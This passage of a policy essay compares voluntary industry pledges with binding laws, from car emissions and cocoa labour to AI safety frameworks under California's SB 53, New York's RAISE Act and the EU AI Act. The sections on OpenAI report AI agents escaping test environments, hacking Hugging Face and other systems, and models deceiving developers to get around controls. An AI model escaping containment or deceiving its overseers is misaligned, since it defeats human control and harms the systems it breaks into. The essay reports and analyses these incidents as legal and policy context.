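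Just before this change, the platforms reduced their commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the measures that eleven services accepted in 2022 and in January 2025. (The group has itself signed the code.) The average fell 31%, from 77 of 132 measures to 53. LinkedIn went from 99 to 47, citing "auditing challenges" and complaining that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. It also dropped every fact-checking measure as out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment rated the risk of election misinformation as high. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments on condition that similar platforms kept theirs, a condition much like the competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks.

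Some of these cuts are less serious than they look. Measures on political advertising account for about a fifth of the reduction, and Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped theirs, saying they did not accept political adverts. American politics may also have contributed, since the new lists appeared two weeks after Meta announced it would end its US fact-checking programme. However, Democracy Reporting International attributes the timing to the code's new legal status, and European governments had likewise accepted more ambitious pollution goals when these were not binding. Companies are likely to make fewer commitments if lawmakers let them choose again before a voluntary code becomes a legal benchmark.

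X was still bound by the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of adverts, and obstructing researchers' access to data. The code had also covered transparency about adverts and access for researchers.

Other cases are less advanced. Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) from the same month covered preliminary findings against TikTok's main feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam adverts. The Commission believes the risk from these adverts remained largely unchanged through Meta's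 first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest that, and none of these cases is about a breach of the disinformation code. After more than three years, it is still hard to say how well the platforms obey the Act.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. At the end of the 1980s the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on reducing pollution, preventing accidents and informing their neighbours. The codes covered how to manage these problems but set no limits on plant emissions. Companies feared tougher laws after Bhopal, but no regulator had offered them a deal or set a deadline.

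In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved faster than other chemical companies. They used 1987–1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, whereas voluntary programmes usually attract cleaner companies. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blame the lack of explicit penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

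Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion using data up to 2001 and adjusting more carefully for who joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that members had far fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an accident is expensive for the plant's owner and embarrassing for the whole industry, whereas few people notice a gradual change in emissions.

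In the 2000s the association started to require outside certification. There is less research on the years since then, and it has not clearly shown that certification reduced members' pollution or accidents. The effect is hard to study because all members had to be certified, leaving no uncertified members for comparison. Certifiers may also have examined the wrong thing, since they check whether a company has a working management system, and a company can have one and still pollute heavily. AI audits raise the same question, because they could examine either a company's paperwork or how its models behave.

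Binding rules on accidents arrived fairly soon, but broken promises do not seem to have caused them. In October 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Texas killed 23 workers. The next year Congress ordered federal agencies to write safety rules, and the first took effect in 1992. Companies obeyed it unevenly. After another explosion killed 15 people at a BP refinery in Texas in 2005, inspectors found violations at many other refineries. General pollution laws applied to the industry throughout, but Congress never turned Responsible Care's promises on pollution into law.

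### Chocolate makers and child labour

In June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted 291 to 115 to fund a federal label for chocolate made without child slavery, after journalists reported that traffickers were selling children to cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The chocolate industry lobbied hard against the label. That September, the companies signed a voluntary agreement with the label's main supporters, Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel, and Congress dropped the measure. Because the House had already passed it, this is unusually good evidence that a voluntary agreement prevented a law.

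The companies then missed one deadline after another:

- July 2005: They had promised an industry-wide system to certify that cocoa was grown without the worst forms of child labour, such as slavery and dangerous work. They did not have one.
- July 2008: The new goal was a system covering half of the cocoa-growing areas of Ivory Coast and Ghana. By now the companies were counting surveys and aid projects as certification, though these could not show whether any particular bag of cocoa was free of child labour.
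- 2010: They had not extended the system to the whole of both countries. The companies, the two governments and the US Department of Labor agreed on a different goal, a 70% cut in the worst forms of child labour by 2020.
- 2020: Researchers at NORC, an institute at the University of Chicago, found that child labour had become more common.

NORC estimated that child labour in cocoa had risen instead of falling by 70%. In the 2018–19 season, 45% of children in farming households in the cocoa-growing areas were doing it, up from 31% ten years earlier. That was about 1.56 million children, most of them doing hazardous work such as using sharp tools. Cocoa production grew by roughly 60% over the same period, so the figure might have been higher without the companies' projects.

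Chocolate makers have gone 25 years without the American labelling law that their promise replaced. In 2016 Congress closed a loophole that had allowed imports made with forced labour if American producers could not meet demand, but the change applied to all goods and did not require companies to certify anything. The EU adopted a general ban on products made with forced labour in 2024, which applies only from December 2027.

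### The four cases compared

| | Cars | Disinformation | Chemicals | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008 | Action on adverts, fake accounts and research | Codes of practice on pollution and safety | Certification by 2005; later, a 70% cut in the worst child labour by 2020 |
| Threat of law | Explicit, from the Commission | Explicit, from the Commission | General fear after Bhopal | A label that the House had approved |
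| Result | 152.3 g | Uneven and hard to measure | Slower pollution cuts than at non-members, but fewer accidents | Every deadline missed; child labour up from 31% to 45% |
| Time to a binding rule | Nearly 11 years | 4 years | About 4 years on accidents; no law replaced the programme | No labelling law in 25 years |
| Rule compared with the promise | Stronger, but later | Real penalties, but platforms choose their commitments under the code | Stronger on accidents | – |
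| Obeyed? | In the laboratory; much less on the road before 2020 | Too early to say | Unevenly | – |

### Which failed promises lead to a law

These cases are not a random sample, because people tend to write about a failed pledge if a law followed it or if the failure was scandalous. Suppose 100 pledges fail and laws follow 20 of them. If people remember 15 of those 20 but 10 of the other 80, a law will have followed 60% of the failures they remember, three times the true rate.

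American electricity companies began joining Climate Challenge, a federal programme, in 1994 and promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) found that participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. Congress never passed a limit on power plants' carbon emissions, and few people outside the field have heard of the programme.

A date and a measurable target, set in advance, do not consistently distinguish the pledges that led to laws from the rest. They clearly helped with cars. By 2006 it was obvious that the industry would miss its 140-gram target, and the law then adopted the monitoring system and measurement method that the EU had used for the pledge. But the chocolate makers had a date from the beginning and a numerical target from 2010, and no law followed. The first disinformation code had no such target, and the EU passed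 a law within four years.

Who received the promise may matter more. Carmakers and platforms made theirs to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. It had publicly threatened to propose one, and it reviewed the results itself. Harkin and Engel, by contrast, needed to win votes in both houses of Congress to carry out their threat, and they repeatedly settled for a new deadline. Responsible Care's members had made no promise to any lawmaker.

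Another possible explanation is that the EU regulates more readily, since both promises that led to a replacement law were European and the other two were American. Legislators may also be more likely to act when a problem affects their own voters. European voters breathe the air and use the platforms in question, whereas the children on cocoa farms live thousands of miles from the legislators who took up their cause. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

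On either explanation, the AI pledges seemed unlikely to lead to laws. The governments that hosted the Seoul summit attached no threat, and the president who received the White House commitments could not pass a law alone. Yet within three years of the first signatures, California, New York and Illinois, which had received neither set of promises, all had laws on the same subjects.

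## AI laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks

Lawmakers in California and New York built their laws around the safety framework, the document that companies had promised in Seoul. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, opens with findings that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as good practice, but that some report too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. The legislators conclude that reporting has to be mandatory.

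The pledges therefore influenced the design of the law, and companies' uneven follow-through became one of the reasons for it, though not the original one. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, about six months before the Seoul deadline. That bill would have required independent audits and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

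Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the resulting bill, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". An early version of SB 53 still included independent audits, but legislators removed them, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

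### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the law's penalty section covers only the large ones. The smaller developers' duties are therefore not much stronger than a pledge, unless the attorney general can enforce them through some other law.

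The table compares the main promises with their equivalents in SB 53.

| Voluntary promise | Duty of a large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Write, publish, implement and comply with one |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul) | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds |
| Don't develop or deploy a model if the risk can't be kept below the threshold (Seoul) | No equivalent; describe how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
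| Report on each significant new model (White House) | Publish a report, including a summary of risk assessments, no later than the model's release |
| Test models with outsiders (White House) | Describe its use of outside assessors, and report how far they were involved with each model |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Describe its security practices |
| Share information about dangers with government (White House) | Report critical safety incidents, and send summaries of risks from internal use |

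The law's publication requirements are clearly stronger than those in the pledges. A large developer that publishes no framework now breaks the law, as does one that releases a model and writes the safety report three weeks later. Google's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" might not work under the law. SB 53 exempts models that a company gives to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a model that anyone with a free account could use.

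SB 53 adds much less on substance. It requires companies to describe their approach to each of ten subjects in their frameworks. A company could set a very high threshold for danger and meet that part of the law by describing the threshold clearly. The law does not require a company to pause.

The law also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full text for five years. These rules could help with pledges that outsiders could not verify, because the attorney general might obtain evidence that the public cannot.

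Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees who sue over retaliation and win can recover legal fees.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is small for a leading developer, as the earlier comparison of fines showed. If a company broke its framework in the same way in 80 separate tests, a court could count one violation or 80, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $80 million.

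### Which document the law binds

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company rewrite them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's permission, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Because the 30 days run from the change, the company may be working under the new version before the public sees it.

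Laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks give them a reason to promise less. One developer's framework might require it to halt work when a model passes a certain test, while another's says only that it "may consider" further safeguards. If both build a model that passes the test and release it without doing anything more, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public faces the same danger from each. A lawyer would advise the first company to use softer wording next time. Platforms reduced their commitments in a similar way just before the EU's disinformation code gained legal status.

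Anthropic separated its ambitions from its legal duties in another way, by putting them in different documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general pause commitment, but this did not change the document Anthropic had designated under the law. SB 53 would have allowed the change even in the designated document, because it requires only that a company promptly publish the new text and its reasons, which Anthropic did.

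A court might not accept such a neat division. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company publishes about managing catastrophic risk, whatever it calls the document. Anthropic could therefore be liable if it publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy when it did not. But it can avoid that risk by announcing that it has changed the policy.

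There are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. Tests become outdated quickly, and a company that could never relax a mistaken rule would hesitate to adopt new ones. Having two documents can also be useful, because a company may be more willing to publish ambitious goals if missing one doesn't expose it to a lawsuit. But California sets almost no minimum standard for the revised frameworks. Public criticism can still embarrass a company that weakens its framework, just as it could when companies weakened their pledges.

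### New York's changes to California's model

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the version that will take effect in January 2027. The earlier text prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text drops the prohibition and limits the fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments also replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing with the $500 million revenue test that California uses.

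Governor Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The concern is fair, because vague duties are hard to follow and easy to dispute. But adopting California's approach moved much of the vagueness into the companies' own documents, which they can interpret themselves. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an even earlier draft would have made developers hire outside auditors, but legislators had removed that requirement before the governor got involved.

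The final law still goes further than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also describes additional rules on disclosing who owns a developer. Large developers must file statements with the state every two years and pay for the office that supervises them, which could make the office's budget more reliable than if it depended on yearly appropriations.

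The most important difference is probably that this office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write regulations. MultiState notes that the office may consider further reporting and publication requirements. If companies make their frameworks vaguer in response to the law, New York could demand more detail without passing another statute. It is not clear that the office could also set minimum safety standards, and companies would probably sue if it tried.

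### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act starts with duties that companies can't edit. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can meet these duties.

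Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, and the European Commission may ask it for more information than it asks of signatories.

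The companies' record on the Seoul pledge was a poor guide to who would sign. Mistral had published no framework, IBM's was thin and xAI's was still a draft, yet all three signed at least the safety chapter. Meta had published its framework on time but did not sign. Mistral's choice may reflect how it expects European regulators to act more than how seriously it takes promises in general.

Signatories must write a safety framework, keep it up to the state of the art, and send it and any updates to the EU's AI Office. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, which is close to the pause commitment. Anthropic signed the code, so it still has an undertaking similar to the one it dropped, now connected to European law. The company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, much as it did under its own policy, but the Commission can disagree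 and, since August 2026, can order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

Breaking the code is not in itself illegal, but a signatory that ignored it would lose an easy way of showing that it complies with the Act. The Commission would then have to decide whether the company had met the underlying duties. This limits how much a company can gain by weakening its framework, because its duties stay the same and compliance becomes harder to show. In California, by contrast, weakening the framework can also weaken the company's legal duty.

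| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Largely as in California, but the state can add reporting rules | Yes, but it must still meet the Act's own duties |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
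| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |

### The complaints about OpenAI's models

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

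OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber abilities with the ability to act independently for long periods. It had no firm evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could act independently for that long. Critics thought the text was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if it meant something else.

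A law should be able to settle this kind of dispute. Under a pledge, OpenAI's interpretation would have been final in practice, but under SB 53 a judge could reject it. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case under SB 53 followed. Even a ruling against OpenAI might have changed little beyond the one model, because the company could have rewritten the disputed sentence before its next release.

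The Midas Project complained again in September 2026, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. A complaint about Astra faces a further difficulty because OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI decide which safeguards are sufficient for a Critical model. To show that OpenAI broke such a rule, someone would probably have to prove that the company skipped the assessment or reached its conclusion in bad faith, rather than just disagree with the conclusion.

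Neither complaint establishes a violation, but both show that watchdogs can use SB 53 as citizens use human rights treaties in Simmons's account, by quoting a company's commitments back to it. However, watchdogs can't bring the case themselves. If the attorney general has other priorities, well-founded and mistaken complaints may both go unanswered, and companies will learn very little about what counts as a violation.

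### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September 2026, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. Bonta already had some influence over the company before the break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, says that in 2025 OpenAI made binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, in return for approval of its restructuring.

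The lawsuit relies heavily on what OpenAI had told people about its safety practices. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
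- it tested them in secure environments, strong enough to stop them from escaping and causing damage;
- it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

According to the complaint, OpenAI removed or left out safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

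The court has not ruled on these allegations. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Other labs having the same problem wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances true, but it might help the company argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.

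The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta alleges that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If Bonta is right, OpenAI's response is a bad sign for laws that depend on companies' own reports. Vinyas (2026) argues in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that stonewalling would make it hard to believe OpenAI's public statements about the value of transparency.

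Bonta is suing under two kinds of law much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements to the public. Public nuisance law lets a court order someone to end a danger that affects a whole community. The complaint's front page doesn't list SB 53 among the statutes, and Vinyas's more detailed list of the claims doesn't include a violation of it either.

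Bonta's reasons for leaving it out aren't public, but the text of SB 53 suggests some. The law mainly requires companies to report incidents that cause death or injury, or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). A break-in at one company is unlikely to qualify. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to pass a test when they broke out, so the company could at least dispute that this provision applies.

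The claim that OpenAI ignored its own policies sounds closer to a breach of SB 53, but internal policies may not be part of the published framework. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. Bonta wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine. SB 53 does not prevent such an order, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

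The case shows a second way in which a voluntary promise can become enforceable. OpenAI's assurances carried no penalty of their own, but consumer law can punish a business for misleading the public whether or not an AI statute exists. A company might respond by making fewer assurances, just as it might weaken its framework under SB 53. That would protect it less here, because the nuisance claim concerns the danger itself and would remain even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

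### Pressure from other authorities

Fifteen states also responded to the incident by jointly demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania's attorney general is a Republican, as is Florida's, who had sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, so support for tougher enforcement extends beyond Democrats like Bonta. However, the fifteen states came together over a break-in, not over the previous year's missed deadlines and vague frameworks.

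OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, after lobbying against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert's view that a stronger law might both help prevent a catastrophe and protect OpenAI's lead by creating obstacles for competitors. OpenAI could have both motives. A company that has just bought expensive safeguards has an interest in making its rivals buy them too, and a law would have to make them do so to solve the collective action problem that Anthropic described.

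The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its inquiry, like Bonta's lawsuit, may depend partly on whether the companies' safety statements were true. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

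Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models, in line with its stated preference for starting with dialogue. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission would have no power over incidents that happen before a model's release, even though it can impose large fines under the Act.

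The Commission would be acting fairly quickly if it opened investigations in December, less than five months after it gained its powers. Companies would then be more likely to expect enforcement, but a long inquiry that ended in a promise to do better could reverse that. American companies also have to consider that Congress might override the state laws, which Cooley says the White House has urged it to do. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict.

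### Do companies that break pledges also break laws?

So far, the lawsuits and investigations have not involved the companies with the worst records on pledges. OpenAI scored highest in the audit of the White House commitments and published its Seoul framework on time, but it now faces lawsuits from California and Florida, an FTC inquiry and probably a European investigation. Anthropic came second in the audit and faces the same FTC and European scrutiny. Mistral and Z.ai, which never published the frameworks they promised, are not involved in any of these cases.

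This is weak evidence that keeping pledges has nothing to do with obeying the law. If an authority had picked one of the twenty Seoul signatories at random to sue, it would have had a 70% chance of picking one of the fourteen that had published something. In practice, authorities investigate companies with powerful models, many users and well-publicised accidents, and those companies also tend to have the staff to write long safety documents. A company that discloses its incidents also gives investigators more information than one that says nothing.

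SB 53's revenue threshold probably exempts several of the signatories that published no framework, so they could ignore their pledges without breaking that law. New York's law is not yet in force. Europe's is in force, but Mistral may have complied by giving the AI Office a framework that the public can't see.

X's record is some evidence that poor follow-through on voluntary commitments is related to poor legal compliance, since the EU fined it partly for failings on subjects covered by the disinformation code it had left. If a court finds that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, the most natural reading will be that some of its promises were unreliable all along and that audits based on its own documents missed this. Poor follow-through and poor compliance might then be related, but only if one measures follow-through by what companies do rather than by what their documents say.

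A proper test would need rulings on several companies that had the same legal duties but included both good and bad records on pledges. At the start of December 2026, California's lawsuit over the break-in had barely begun, and there was no known penalty under SB 53. More data may help less than hoped. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but the law requires it to combine the figures and remove the companies' names. The law also exempts the original reports from public records requests. Outsiders could learn of a dozen serious incidents without being able to tell whether the companies responsible had kept their earlier promises.

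## New voluntary pledges and stalled federal bills in 2026

By the start of December 2026, three states had passed laws on advanced AI, but Congress had not. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies had signed another voluntary accord. Federal bills were pending at the time, so the accord is a recent case in which to test whether voluntary pledges forestall binding law. There is little sign that it stopped a law that would otherwise have passed, mainly because the president already opposed one.

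### What the six companies signed

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier sets of pledges, are not among the six.

News reports give the document two names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump wants federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is probably the formal title, and Duball uses it too. The document is two pages long, including a page of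 signatures.

The text describes four layers of oversight, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls against hacking and against help with biological or chemical weapons;
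2. an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management similarly, with separate teams to run the controls, check them and report to the board. But government supervisors can also examine banks and order changes, and the accord has no equivalent.

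Some of the wording is noncommittal. By Mascellino's account, companies "should" establish the four layers, although ANI's report describes them as a mandate. At the end of the text, the companies state more firmly that they are committed to these steps whether or not a law requires them. This can fairly be called a promise, and Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a penalty for breaking it or named anyone to enforce it.

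The companies also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This link to legislation is much weaker than the one in the 2023 commitments, which the companies intended to keep until regulation took over. Zuckerberg told reporters that the new accord was "a start", which is roughly what the White House said about the 2023 commitments.

According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. That report gave reason to doubt that an internal team would be enough. The accord's second layer is meant to give such staff more power, but the text does not specify what happens if executives overrule them.

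### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had announced the group two months earlier (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The dates and commitments below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

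| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether there is one, if the company names it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
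| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Whether it met, if the company reports it |

These dates partly address the criticism that AI pledges are too vague to judge. Wang and colleagues had to create their own indicators to score the 2023 commitments, but anyone can ask Meta on 1 January 2027 who its auditor is. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, so outsiders could identify the companies that missed it.

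But a promise can have a clear date and still require very little. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met the deadline even if the audit has not begun, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The board meeting is only a goal. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, so it may need to do little more than add compliance to the agenda. Amodei had publicly called for outside evaluators inside AI companies two weeks before signing. If OpenAI and Anthropic meet these commitments, that may again be a selection effect.

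LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that the repercussions for a company that misses one are unknown. Stan's word, "voluntary", seems more accurate.

### What an auditor could find

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. The accord's text supports him, since auditors assess whether controls are operating "as intended" and the company decides what is intended. Weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar problem because certifiers checked management systems rather than pollution.

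Two commentaries by people in the auditing business warn that nobody checks the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules for auditors would also protect careful ones from being undercut by careless ones. Both authors have a commercial interest in the issue, since Desai's firm sells AI audits and strict rules for auditors tend to favour established firms.

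There is still good evidence for the concern. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. AI companies may care more than those factories did about hiring an auditor outsiders respect, but they don't have to hire one.

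Even an honest auditor may have little effect. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen wants agreed ways to measure risk, channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Companies do promise in the accord to fix problems, and they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But under the accord's four layers, the auditor reports findings only to the company's board, so the public and the government may never learn that a company failed.

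Another set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in the same week as the December deadlines. The ten principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, and their signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to LaCasse, they include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control, and it is unclear how binding they are. They are closer to the 2023 promise to "prioritise" research than to a promise to hire an auditor by a set date, so it will be hard to show that a company has broken one.

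### Whether the accord stopped a federal law

On 29 September, the day of the signing, senators objected to a bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, that would create an AI Safety Board, and to another from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. One senator's objection is enough to stop a bill when its sponsor is trying to pass it without a vote, so the objections don't show how much support the bills had. They also may not be connected to the signing, since the same senators might well have objected the day before.

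Dates also coincide by chance. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly two years before the accord, and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year before it, but neither decision plausibly caused the accord.

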